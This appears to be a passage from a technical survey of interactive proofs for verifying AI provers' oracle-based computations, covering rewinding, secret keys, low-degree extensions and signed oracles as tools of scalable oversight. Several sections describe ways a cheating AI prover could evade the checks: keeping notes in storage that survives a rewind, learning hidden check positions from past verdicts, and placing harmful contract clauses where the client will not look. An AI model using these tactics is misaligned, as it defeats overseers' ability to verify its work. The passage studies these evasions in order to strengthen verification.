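Some procedures should not tolerate a wrong answer, because a single finding can rightly change the result. In the drug-discovery example of Chiesa and colleagues, a molecule must pass every test. If it fails the toxicity test, passing 19 other tests does not make it safe. A rule that accepted the molecule after 19 successes out of 20 would be more robust, but it would no longer check that the molecule passes every test. Similarly, acceptable terms elsewhere in a contract do not offset a clause that imposes unlimited liability.

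With 20 tests this hardly matters, since the partner can have all of them repeated. It matters when there are thousands of tests or millions of clauses and the client cannot tell in advance which could be decisive. If the client can tell, it can check those answers in full and sample the rest. A lawyer might know, for instance, that only the clauses on liability and termination could ruin the company. But a prover may exploit this, for example by placing an unlimited liability in a clause about delivery dates.

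For the remaining cases, sampling can establish only a weaker claim. If the lawyer accepts all of 459 randomly chosen clauses, the client can be 99% confident, without a prover, that fewer than 1% of the clauses are unacceptable. That claim still allows up to 9,999 unacceptable clauses.

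## Assuming control over the prover, or a secret key

Random checks expose a false list of answers only if the prover settles on the list before it learns which entries the client will check. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the prover send the whole list. The client then applies the rule to the list itself and asks the lawyer about a few hundred random entries. This is enough if the computation is robust and only the lawyer's time matters.

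The fingerprint and the checksums of Chen and colleagues are useful when the computation is too long for the verifier to run. Two papers from late 2026 replace them with other ways to hold the prover to its answers. Guan and colleagues let the verifier restore the prover to an earlier state, and Goldwasser and Kalai give the verifier a secret key. Both methods still require robustness.

### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

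A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can save the model's state mid-conversation and restore it later. The restored model has no record of anything that happened after the save. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof. Formally, the prover is a function that maps the verifier's messages so far to a reply, and the verifier may ask for the reply to any sequence of messages. Soundness must hold against every such function, even one that would take unlimited time to compute. If the prover uses random numbers, the saved state must include them, so that the same sequence of messages always gets the same reply.

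Suppose the verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has worked out its list of answers. The verifier asks for entry 12, restores the state, and asks for entry 481,516, so the second reply cannot depend on the first question. The saved state determines the prover's reply for every entry, so together these replies form a complete, fixed list, even though the prover never sent it. Kilian's protocol uses a fingerprint to fix the list, but this works only against provers that cannot break the hash function.

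If the prover answers truthfully whenever the verifier asks for an entry, then its list is the true one, which does not lead to the false output it claims. The protocol therefore reads from the same saved state for the random checks and for the proof that the list leads to the claimed output.

Rewinding does not replace robustness, because a prover that lies about a single clause tells the same lie after every restore.

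### The protocol and its costs

The protocol of Guan and colleagues has four steps:

1. The prover runs the procedure and records every oracle answer and the output of every gate. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which produces a longer string. The encodings of any two different records differ in a constant fraction of their places. The prover keeps the string, and the verifier saves the prover's state.
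2. The prover shows that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. An ordinary proof for circuits is enough here, because the recorded answers take the place of the oracle. The verifier sends random challenges, and the prover works out further long strings in response. To read one place in a string, the verifier restores the state from just after the prover fixed that string and asks for that place.
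3. The verifier picks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ oracle gates at random. The prover states the recorded question and answer for each gate and shows that they match the encoding.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer agrees.

The encoding is needed because the verifier reads only a few places of the record. Without it, a record with one false gate could differ from a correct one in a single place, which the verifier would almost certainly miss.

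The verifier can accept a false claim in three ways. The prover's string may be far from the encoding of any valid record, the prover may misstate an entry in step 3, or the random sample may miss every false answer. The proof bounds these three probabilities by 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, so the total probability of error is at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol 26 times, each time from the prover's initial state, reduces it to below one in a trillion.

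For a circuit with $n$ input bits, $m$ output bits and $g$ gates, the costs of one run are as follows, where $\widetilde{O}$ again omits logarithmic factors:

| Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Verifier's oracle queries | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Verifier's time for each input | $\widetilde{O}(n + m + 1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Verifier's preparation, once for each circuit | $\widetilde{O}(n + m + g)$ |
| Honest prover's time | $O(n + m + g) + \widetilde{O}(1/\varepsilon)$ |
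| Rounds | $O(\log(n + m + g))$ |

Unlike in the checksum protocol of Chen and colleagues, these resource requirements do not depend on how many levels of adaptive queries the procedure has, because the prover fixes the whole record at once.

In the preparation step, the verifier reads the entire circuit and stores a summary of it. A company that reviews thousands of contracts with the same procedure does this only once, but for a single contract the preparation cancels out the time saved. The verifier can skip this step if the circuit has a short description, such as "take the majority of a million answers". The theorem also assumes that the oracle queries are short. A clause number is short enough, but a question containing the full text of a long clause may not be.

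Separate copies of the prover that cannot communicate can serve the same purpose as rewinding, as in the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano proposed for debate. Guan and colleagues prove that the two approaches can verify the same computations, but their conversion from rewinding to two provers weakens the guarantee. As in the two-prover protocol for quantum computations, the verifier repeats one randomly chosen question to the second prover and compares the answers. If the first prover answers just one of 1,000 questions inconsistently, this comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it. With 1,000 questions, a rewinding protocol with error 1/3 becomes a two-prover protocol whose error may be as high as 99.93%, and the verifier would need about 1,650 repetitions to bring the error back to 1/3.

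### The experiments

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the majority votes about handwritten digits described earlier. They ran it once for each image and circuit size, with an error of at most $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. The table shows medians for some of the sizes, with times calculated from the ratios they report.

| Oracle answers in the vote | Verifier's queries | Time to compute the vote directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
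|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 16,384 | 75 | 0.004 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 0.24 ms | 0.95 ms | 15 ms |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 230 ms |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 16 ms | 1.9 ms | 910 ms |

The verifier becomes faster than direct computation at about seven million answers. At the largest size, it takes an eighth as long and makes 840,000 times fewer queries. The prover takes about 60 times as long as direct computation on large circuits.

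The times understate the benefit for a slow oracle, because the experiment looked up the oracle's answers in a precomputed table. If each answer took one second, the prover would still need four and a half hours to collect all 16,384, but the verifier could collect the 75 it needs in just over a minute.

The verifier needs few queries because the votes were not close. At the median ε of about 0.31, the winning side has about 81% of the votes. The verifier samples just enough answers to keep the probability of missing every false one at or below $2^{-41}$. For the same error probability, an ε of 0.01 would require 2,828 queries, more than the total number of answers in the two smallest circuits, and an ε of 0.001 would require about 28,400.

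A vote this clear does not need a prover, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. A client that knows the margin is this wide can get the result just as reliably from a little over 100 random answers. The protocol is meant for procedures that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and the experiment includes neither. The prover was also an ordinary program, and the timings leave out the time needed to save and restore its state. A large AI model has a much larger state to copy, and the verifier restores it before reading each place.

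A second experiment compares rewinding with hashing on a computation without an oracle. Flock is a fast proof system for checking many evaluations of BLAKE3, a common hash function, at once. Like practical versions of Micali's protocol, it uses a hash function to fingerprint long strings and to derive the verifier's challenges. Guan and colleagues kept the underlying proof but replaced the fingerprints with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. For about a million evaluations, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

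The gain comes partly from not having to hash the strings or compute them in full, and partly from a lower security setting. A cheating Flock prover can try proofs in private until the challenges suit it. If each attempt succeeded with probability $2^{-40}$, a computer making a billion attempts a second would need about 20 minutes. Flock therefore uses a much stricter setting, whereas a rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it. Other interactive protocols also prevent private attempts, so the comparison does not show how much rewinding saves over a hash function at the same security setting.

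### A prover that keeps notes

Guan and colleagues emphasize that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use any storage that the verifier does not rewind. For example, the prover could save the verifier's random challenges and choice of oracle gates to a file that survives the rewind. When the verifier returns to an earlier state, the prover could read the file and reply as though it had encoded a different record chosen to pass those checks, and the verifier may see nothing unusual.

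A file on a shared disk is the obvious case, but a message to another AI system or a request to a website that keeps a log would also work. A language model would probably have to run a program to compute the encoding, so the verifier must restore the model, the program and all their files together. Guan and colleagues suggest using a virtual machine (a simulated computer whose entire state the operator can save) or trusted hardware. Neither helps if the machine has an outside connection the operator has overlooked.

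A developer training its own model can meet this requirement more easily than the client in the contract example. A client that uses a model over the internet can resend the beginning of a conversation and continue it differently, but this counts as rewinding only if the provider's computers keep no record of the earlier versions, which the client cannot check.

### Hiding the checks with a secret key

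A client that does not control the prover's computers can keep its choice of checks secret instead. Goldwasser and Kalai use this idea for a proof that consists of a single message from the prover:

1. Before the prover starts, a setup program picks about $\lambda/\varepsilon$ random positions in the list of oracle calls. Here λ is the security parameter, which determines how hard the cryptography is to break. The program gives the verifier a secret key that contains the positions and publishes parameters that conceal them.
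2. The prover runs the procedure and makes a table of all its oracle calls. It sends a fingerprint of the record and the table, together with a short proof that each step follows the rules and that the table matches the record.
3. With the secret key, the verifier extracts from this proof the question and answer at each hidden position. It puts the questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers agree.

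The prover cannot tell which positions the verifier will extract, so it cannot lie only at the other positions. With λ = 128, a common choice in cryptography, and ε = 0.01, the verifier makes 12,800 queries.

Soundness is hard to prove because the verifier extracts only a few entries, and nothing guarantees that all the entries it might have extracted belong to one consistent record. Goldwasser and Kalai solve this by assigning a number to every possible state of the computation: the smallest number of wrong oracle answers needed to reach it. The number is zero at the start. A correct step cannot raise it, and a wrong answer raises it by at most one. For a procedure with $Q$ oracle calls, robustness ensures that the number is at least $\varepsilon Q$ at any false "yes". The number must therefore rise by at least $\varepsilon Q$ during the computation, so on average at least a fraction $\varepsilon$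 of the entries the verifier could extract must be wrong.

To calculate these numbers, the security proof goes through every possible state of the computer's memory, about $2^S$ states for $S$ bits. The cryptography therefore has to withstand attacks of that size, and the keys and proofs get longer as $S$ grows. A long computation benefits more if it stores only a running count, which needs a small $S$, than if it builds up a long report.

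Goldwasser and Kalai also construct proofs that the prover can update after each step, without keeping the earlier history. Nobody knows during setup how many oracle calls the computation will have made when someone checks it, so the setup program picks hidden positions for ranges of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 700,000 calls, the verifier uses the range of length 1,048,576 and skips the hidden positions beyond the last call, which are roughly a third of the total. The program picks $2\lambda/\varepsilon$ positions in each range to make up for the skipped ones. The guarantee applies only to states that are themselves robust, so it does not cover a running count.

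Each key has a fixed set of secret positions, so reusing a key is risky if the prover learns the verdicts. Suppose the key hides 2,800 positions in a list of a million. The prover divides the list into 10,000 blocks of 100 and sends 10,000 proofs about contracts that pass by a wide margin, lying about a different block in each proof. Whenever the client accepts, the prover learns that the block it lied about contains no hidden position. About three quarters of the blocks contain none, so the prover can then safely lie about roughly 750,000 clauses.

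The definition of soundness in Goldwasser and Kalai's paper does not cover this attack, because its cheating prover sees only the public parameters and never learns the verdict on an earlier proof. The client should notice the roughly 2,400 rejections along the way and could then generate a new key. But if developers use the verdicts to train the model, training supplies the information needed for the attack, so they would have to replace the key often, perhaps for every proof.

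### Why the verifier needs a secret

If only the holder of a key can check a proof, an auditor or a court can rely on it only by trusting the key holder. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that robustness alone is not enough to remove the need for the key if the verifier is deterministic (makes no random choices).

Suppose a deterministic verifier without a secret asks the lawyer about 1,000 of the million clauses to confirm a majority. The prover writes the proof that an honest prover would send if the lawyer accepted every clause. It then runs the verifier's program to find out which 1,000 clauses the verifier will ask about. If the lawyer accepts exactly those clauses and rejects the other 999,000, every check succeeds and the verifier accepts a false claim. The vote is robust, since 499,001 answers would have to change to produce a majority, but the proof is wrong only about clauses that the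 verifier does not check.

This is not yet a proof, because the lawyer's opinions must be fixed before the setup program chooses the public parameters. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore let the prover choose the contract after seeing the parameters, and have it copy the parameters into the contract. The lawyer's opinions can then include a suitable set for every possible choice of parameters. This requires the parameters to be shorter than the contract.

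The verifier might also ask about other contracts and would notice wrong answers there, so the oracle gives the bad answers only for a small random share of contracts. With $v$ queries, the attack still succeeds with probability about $1/(4v)$. For 1,000 queries, this is one in 4,000, far more than a secure protocol allows.

The theorem rules out a general scheme for deterministic public verification of robust computations if the verifier makes $o(Q)$ queries and the public parameters have length $o(n)$, however long the proof is. The oracle in the argument is contrived, because a real lawyer's opinions don't depend on a protocol's parameters. But an AI system that writes the contract could achieve a similar effect with an ordinary lawyer. If it knows in advance which places the client will check, it can put the harmful clauses elsewhere.

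The theorem does not apply to a verifier that makes its random choices after the proof arrives. If the prover publishes its full list of answers, anyone can check it with a fresh random sample and no key, but the proof is as long as the list. Goldwasser and Kalai assume that the oracle signs its answers, and obtain short proofs that anyone can check.

### Cryptographic assumptions

The three short ways of tying the prover to a robust computation's answers depend on different assumptions.

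| Method | What must hold | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and sampling | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Whoever questions the prover |
| Rewinding | The prover keeps no information after a restore | Whoever controls the prover's computer |
| Secret key | Learning with errors is sub-exponentially hard | Whoever holds the key |

Learning with errors is the problem of finding $n$ secret numbers from many linear equations modulo some number, where each equation has a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve it quickly. Sub-exponential hardness means, roughly, that for some constant $c > 0$ no attack succeeds in $2^{n^c}$ steps. The problem must also remain hard for an attacker who can query the oracle. This is plausible when the oracle is a lawyer, but less obvious when it is a powerful computing service.

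Guan and colleagues say rewinding has the advantage of needing no such assumption, and they cite recent results by AI systems as a reason for caution. Two preprints claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT (the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true) grows exponentially with the number of variables. A third assumes these results and derives a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which many digital signatures use. Guan and colleagues describe all three as still under review.

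OpenAI announced the first refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its own hours later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI also used Lean to check a version of its proof with a slightly weaker time bound that would still refute the hypothesis, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. Two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are leading an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They had not finished it at the time of the announcement and wrote that their participation should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

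Even if the refutations are correct, they do not break the protocols that use a fingerprint or a secret key. Both algorithms are theoretical, and Tamindir reports that, according to Williams, OpenAI had looked for consequences for encryption and was reasonably confident there were none. A refutation would also not necessarily contradict the assumption about learning with errors. For example, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in $2^{n/\log n}$ steps would refute the exponential time hypothesis, but for large $n$ it would still take far more than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, and sub-exponential hardness can hold with $c = 1/2$ or less. Translating learning with errors into 3-SAT would also increase the number of variables, slowing such an attack further.

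## Assuming an oracle with algebraic structure

Fingerprints, rewinding and secret keys keep the prover from changing its list of answers, but random checks are still likely to miss a single lie in a list of a million. A low-degree oracle evaluates a polynomial of low degree, including at points that are not strings of zeros and ones. With such an oracle, one lie forces the prover to lie almost everywhere else too, so one random query can check a million answers, and the computation does not have to be robust.

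### The low-degree extension of a table

A low-degree extension of a table of bits is a polynomial of low degree that agrees with the table on strings of zeros and ones. The simplest kind, the multilinear extension, has degree at most 1 in each variable. For a table $f$ with four entries, it is

$$\tilde f(X_1, X_2) = f(0,0)(1-X_1)(1-X_2) + f(0,1)(1-X_1)X_2 + f(1,0)X_1(1-X_2) + f(1,1)X_1X_2.$$

The factor next to each entry equals 1 at that entry's position and 0 at the other three. Suppose the lawyer rejects clause 01 and accepts clauses 00, 10 and 11. The formula then simplifies to $1 - X_2 + X_1X_2$, which has these values modulo 7:

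| | $X_2=0$ | $X_2=1$ | $X_2=2$ | $X_2=3$ | $X_2=4$ | $X_2=5$ | $X_2=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1=0$ | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| $X_1=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1=2$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| $X_1=3$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $X_1=4$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| $X_1=5$ | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| $X_1=6$ | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The lawyer's four answers are in the top left corner. If a prover falsely claims that the lawyer accepts all four clauses, the extension of the prover's table is 1 everywhere. It differs from the true extension at 36 of the 49 points, although the prover lied about only one clause.

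Two different polynomials of total degree at most $D$ agree on at most a fraction $D/|\mathbb{F}|$ of all points, where $\mathbb{F}$ is the field, the number system in which the parties calculate, and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is its size. In the example, the bound is 2/7, or 14 of the 49 points, and the polynomials agree at 13. A million clauses need 20 variables, so the degree is at most 20. With arithmetic modulo $2^{31}-1$, the extensions of two different tables then agree at fewer than one point in 100 million, even if the tables differ in only one entry.

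Suppose the prover sends the client a list of a million answers, and the oracle can evaluate the extension of the lawyer's true answers. The client picks a random point, calculates the extension of the prover's list there, and asks the oracle for its own value at that point. If even one answer in the list is false, the two values almost certainly differ. If they match, the client can accept the whole list after one query and apply any of the three rules to it, including parity.

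For these rules, the client does not even need a prover. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, describe a shortcut that they credit to Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka. For a multilinear extension in $n$ variables,

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} f(x) = 2^n \tilde f\left(\tfrac12, \ldots, \tfrac12\right).$$

Modulo 7, one half is 4, because $2 \cdot 4 = 8 = 1$. The table has a 6 at $(4,4)$, and $4 \cdot 6 = 24 = 3$, the number of acceptable clauses. With 20 variables and a large prime, one such query is enough to count the acceptable clauses in the whole contract. But the answer depends on all million entries, so whoever operates the oracle has to collect and combine them first.

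### Algebrization

The extension also lets the verifier complete the last step of sumcheck by querying the oracle for its value at a point such as $(5,3)$.

Fortnow had used this idea to show that IP equals PSPACE for certain oracles. Because he gave both classes the same oracle, it had to contain its own extension, the extension of that extension, and so on without end. Aaronson and Wigderson avoid this by giving the extension to only one side. In their definition, an inclusion $\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{D}$ algebrizes if

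$$\mathcal{C}^{A} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\tilde A}$$

for every oracle $A$ and every low-degree extension $\tilde A$ of it. They prove that Shamir's theorem algebrizes, so a verifier with access to the extension can check any PSPACE computation that queries the original oracle. This proof is statistically sound, but its honest prover may need exponential time.

The extension does not make every question easy. Suppose the oracle holds two exponentially long tables, and the question is whether both have a 1 in the same place. Aaronson and Wigderson show that for some oracles no efficient algorithm can decide this, even with the extension. A short written proof also cannot convince an efficient verifier that the answer is "no", although an interactive proof can.

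### One query for a whole computation

Checking the million-answer list takes one query, but the client still has to read the list and apply the rule. Chen and colleagues remove this work with a protocol for procedures too long for the verifier to run. Their oracle $O$ is a polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable, and each query is a number in a large field. The procedure makes at most $S$ queries.

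The prover has to fix each of two polynomials with a polynomial commitment, a short message that ties the prover to one polynomial of limited degree. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point, with a short proof that the value is right.

1. The prover runs the procedure. It constructs a polynomial $G$ whose value at $i$ is the $i$-th question, and a polynomial $F$ that satisfies $F(X) = O(G(X))$ everywhere, so that $F(i)$ is the $i$-th answer. It sends commitments to both.
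2. With Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that it knows polynomials that match the commitments, and that the procedure asks the questions $G(i)$ and returns "yes" when it receives the answers $F(i)$.
3. The verifier picks a random point $u$, and the prover reveals $G(u)$ and $F(u)$ with proofs that they match the commitments.
4. The verifier asks the oracle for its value at $G(u)$ and accepts if this is $F(u)$.

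For example, let the oracle be $O(z) = z^2$ modulo 101, and suppose the procedure queries it at 3, 5 and 7. An honest prover can use $G(X) = 2X + 1$ and $F(X) = (2X+1)^2$, which gives the answers 9, 25 and 49. A cheating prover can change the last answer to 50 by adding $(X-1)(X-2)/2$ to $F$, which leaves the other two answers unchanged. The verifier picks $u = 10$, and the prover reveals $G(10) = 21$ and the altered $F$'s value at 10, which is 73. The oracle's value at 21 is $441 \equiv 37$, not 73, so the verifier rejects.

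The prover could choose a different false polynomial, but the commitment limits its degree to $S \cdot d = 6$. It can therefore agree with $O(G(X))$ at no more than 6 of the 101 points. In general, a false list of answers survives the check with probability at most

$$\frac{S \cdot d}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

apart from the negligible chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. With a million queries, degree 1,000 and a field of size $2^{128}$, this is about 3 in $10^{30}$.

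The bound is the same whether the prover lies about one answer or all of them, so the computation can depend on every answer. The queries can also be adaptive, because the prover commits to all queries and answers before it learns $u$.

Soundness is computational and relies on the hardness of the short integer solution problem, which is to find small integers, not all zero, that solve a random system of linear equations modulo some number. An efficient method for solving this problem could let the prover open a commitment in two different ways.

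The verifier's time is proportional to the input length plus the query length, with an extra factor that depends on the strength of the cryptography. The honest prover does much more work, because determining $F$ can take $S \cdot d$ oracle queries (a billion with the numbers above), mostly at points the procedure never queries.

### One variable or many

If the polynomial has only one variable and a low degree, the client can reconstruct it by querying the oracle and then treat it as an ordinary program. For degree 1,000, this takes 1,001 queries, after which Kilian's protocol works without further queries. The protocol of Chen and colleagues therefore reduces the client's queries only from 1,001 to one, even when the procedure makes a million.

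The difference is larger for a database such as the web, the use that Chen and colleagues suggest. A one-variable polynomial that matches an arbitrary table of a million bits may need a degree of almost a million, so they propose the multilinear extension, which has 20 variables. Their formal theorem covers only one variable, but the protocol carries over if the prover commits to 20 polynomials for the questions, one for each coordinate. The degree of $F$ is then at most $20S$. The client could not learn this oracle with little work, because the extension has a million independent coefficients.

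### Random oracles with algebraic structure

Cryptographers had already used low-degree oracles for incrementally verifiable computation. A low-degree random oracle is a polynomial in several variables, chosen at random from those whose degree in each variable is below a fixed limit. *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* (Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, 2022) constructs succinct arguments for all NP computations that query such an oracle. The method merges many claims about the oracle's answers into one that is easier to check.

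This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for ordinary random oracles. Changing a single value of a low-degree polynomial makes it no longer low-degree, and the honest prover's program only has to work for low-degree oracles. If a cheating prover runs that program with one oracle answer changed, the program is therefore no longer guaranteed to produce a convincing proof.

The known arguments for low-degree random oracles are only computationally sound, and Barbara and colleagues leave open whether statistical soundness is possible. In slides on their result, they conjecture that no succinct noninteractive argument for these oracles is secure against a prover that makes few queries but has unlimited computing time. If the conjecture is true, algebraic structure would not remove the need for a cryptographic assumption in such arguments.

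The slides also describe the structured oracle models as hard to realize in practice. An ordinary hash function, the usual substitute for a random oracle, is not a low-degree polynomial. *Proof-Carrying Data From Arithmetized Random Oracles* (Chen, Chiesa and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a different model, the arithmetized random oracle. It represents what anyone can do with a hash function's public program, which is to translate its steps into polynomials and evaluate them at inputs other than bit strings. The approach does not apply to an oracle such as a lawyer, who has no program to translate.

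### Who can evaluate the extension?

A database is the most plausible low-degree oracle because its operator has the whole table. But the extension's value at a random point depends on nearly every entry. For a web snapshot of $2^{50}$ bits, about 140 terabytes, a computer that processes a billion entries a second would take 13 days to compute one value. A procedure with 1,000 lookups could require the honest prover to obtain 50,000 such values.

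The client also has to trust whoever computes the value it requests. If the prover runs the service, it can report whatever value makes the final check succeed. The client cannot check the value by looking up a few entries, because a single altered entry can change it.

If a trusted party has the complete snapshot, it could instead publish an ordinary fingerprint, which it can compute in one pass through the data. The prover could then use Kilian's protocol to show that every entry it looked up matches the fingerprint and that the procedure returns "yes". This also gives computational soundness, and the client makes no queries. For a fixed snapshot, the extension is therefore mainly useful to a client that wants statistical soundness, which a fingerprint cannot provide.

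A person cannot answer the additional questions, because no clause corresponds to a point like $(5,3)$. An assistant could calculate the value from the lawyer's answers, but only after the lawyer has judged every clause, which is the work the client wanted to avoid.

Laboratory experiments have the same problem, because a point between the codes of two molecules does not describe a third molecule. The closest substitute is a mixture of samples, since the concentration of a substance in a mixture is a weighted average of its concentrations in the samples. But in an equal mixture of a million samples, a change in one sample moves the average by a millionth of that change, which is too little for an assay to detect. The protocol works because it uses arithmetic modulo a prime, where changes are not small or large.

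The check is just as sensitive to honest mistakes. If the prover predicts the lawyer's answers, a single wrong prediction makes its polynomial wrong at almost every point, so the client rejects even if the final result is correct. The client therefore cannot allow for a few mismatches, although it can when checking a robust computation.

### Oracles that a model can learn

Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step toward one for oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. Such a protocol might work with human judgment, which follows patterns but is not a polynomial. Their proof covers only oracles that are exactly low-degree polynomials, and they list learnable oracles as an open problem. The related papers from late 2026, by Guan and colleagues and by Goldwasser and Kalai, rely on robustness or signed answers instead.

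Simplicity alone is not enough for efficient verification. The possible lawyers in the impossibility proof for the AND rule are all simple. One accepts every clause, and each of the others rejects a single clause, whose number can be written in 20 bits. A model that always predicts "acceptable" is at least 99.9999% accurate for each of them, so by the usual standards of machine learning they are very easy to learn. Yet the client needs 500,000 queries to check a claim of "yes" with error probabilities of 1/3.

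Low-degree polynomials avoid this problem because any two distinct ones differ almost everywhere. A protocol for learnable oracles would need a similar guarantee that any two possible lawyers who disagree about one clause also disagree about many other questions the client can ask. Otherwise the client could learn the lawyer's judgment only approximately, and the computation would again have to tolerate the remaining errors.

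## Assuming the oracle signs its answers

In the impossibility proof, the client can confirm a reported answer only by asking the lawyer again. A lawyer who cannot say anything about the point $(5,3)$ can still sign an answer about clause 12, and the client can then check the signature instead of asking again. If the lawyer signs every answer, the computation does not have to be robust and the client does not need an honest opponent.

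### Signatures and signed oracles

A digital signature scheme consists of three programs:

- **Gen** produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key.
- **Sign** uses the signing key to compute a signature on a message.
- **Verify** uses the verification key to decide whether a signature on a message is valid.

The scheme is unforgeable if an attacker with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many other messages of its choice.

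A signed oracle attaches a signature to each answer. If $f$ is the original oracle and $\mathsf{sk}$ the signing key, the signed oracle returns

$$\hat f(q) = (a, \sigma), \qquad a = f(q), \qquad \sigma = \mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, (q, a)).$$

The signature covers the question and the answer together. If the lawyer signed only the word "acceptable", a prover could attach that signature to any clause. The signed question must also include the clause's text or a fingerprint of it, because otherwise a prover could reuse a signature on "clause 12 is acceptable" for clause 12 of any contract.

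The cheating prover in the impossibility proof runs the honest prover's program but changes the lawyer's answer about one clause. If the oracle signs its answers, the program also needs a signature on the changed answer, which the cheating prover cannot produce.

### From signed answers to a short proof

Suppose the lawyer rejects only clause 481,516, and the AI system claims that the procedure returns "yes" under the AND rule. In the simplest protocol, the system sends the client all one million answers with their signatures, and the client checks the signatures and applies the rule. For the rule to return "yes", the list must contain a signed "acceptable" for clause 481,516, which the lawyer never signed. The client therefore catches the false claim without asking the lawyer anything, whereas 180 random checks would miss the rejected clause more than 99.9% of the time. A signature is typically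 64 bytes, so a million would take up 64 megabytes. An ordinary computer could check them in minutes.

This protocol is too slow if the computation is much longer, and it reveals every question and answer to the client. A succinct argument avoids both problems:

1. The prover runs the procedure and records every question, answer and signature.
2. It proves that it knows a record in which the procedure follows its steps and returns "yes", and in which every signature is valid.
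3. The client checks this proof with the lawyer's verification key.

Checking such a record is an ordinary calculation that makes no oracle queries, so Kilian's protocol works again.

The prover must prove that it knows a record with valid signatures that leads to "yes", because such a record exists even when the claim is false. It can contain a valid signature on the false answer about clause 481,516, which is what the signing program would output if the lawyer signed that answer. The argument must therefore guarantee that one can extract the record from any prover that succeeds. If the claim is false, the extracted record contains a false answer with a valid signature, so extracting it would amount to forging a signature. The difficulty of forgery rules out only provers with limited computing power, so soundness is computational.

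### The work that signatures do not save

The honest prover needs a signed answer to every question in the procedure, and a prediction of the lawyer's answer has no signature, so the lawyer still has to judge all million clauses. In debate and in the protocols for robust computations, the prover can predict most of the lawyer's answers, and the lawyer only has to answer the verifier's few queries.

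Chiesa and colleagues present signed oracles as a new approach to scalable oversight, but when the answers come from human judgment, signing reduces the client's queries, not the total human work. The approach is more useful when signing takes little work, as with a database, or when many clients rely on the same answers. If 1,000 clients want to check the same contract, a lawyer has to judge each clause only once.

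A lawyer who has judged every clause could also apply the AND rule and sign the result. Separate signatures are useful when the answers come from several sources, or when the calculation that combines them is too long for the signers to perform.

### From signature cards to application oracles

Cryptographers first used signed oracles to construct proofs about other proofs. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) gives the example of Alice, who computes $y = F(x)$, and Bob, who uses her result to compute $z = G(y)$. Bob wants to convince others that $z = G(F(x))$ without repeating Alice's lengthy calculation. He can prove that he computed $G$ correctly and that he has a valid proof from Alice that $y = F(x)$.

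Bob's proof must guarantee that one can extract Alice's proof from it, because here too it is not enough for Alice's proof to exist. Methods with a strong enough guarantee relied on a random oracle, so Bob would have to prove something about a computation that queries an oracle.

Chiesa and Tromer solve this with a device that accepts an input $x$, generates fresh random bits $r$, and returns $r$ with a signature on $(x, r)$. The prover uses the device, but the verifier only checks signatures. Because Bob can check Alice's proof without querying the oracle, he can prove that he checked it correctly. They suggest using signature cards, security chips or a trusted internet service as the device. Later papers call this setting the signed random oracle model. Barbara and colleagues point out that a signed random oracle is harder to put into practice than an ordinary one.

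Only the proof system uses the device's random bits. In autumn 2026, two papers independently applied the idea to sources that a computation consults for information, such as a physician or a database.

| | Chiesa and colleagues | Goldwasser and Kalai |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the proof | A conversation | One message, which the prover can update as the computation continues |
| Who can check it | The verifier in the conversation | Anyone |
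| Hides the questions and answers | Yes | Not a goal of the paper |
| Assumption besides unforgeable signatures | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Learning with errors is hard, in most cases sub-exponentially |
| Verifier's oracle queries | One, to obtain the verification key | None |

Chiesa and colleagues use a version of Kilian's protocol that keeps the prover's record secret. A cheating prover may succeed in a single run with probability about 3/4, so the verifier repeats the protocol. After 128 runs, the probability is about one in $10^{16}$, apart from the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. The verifier's time grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the computation's length. A transcript of the conversation does not convince anyone else, because the secrecy guarantee means that the verifier could have generated a similar one without the prover.

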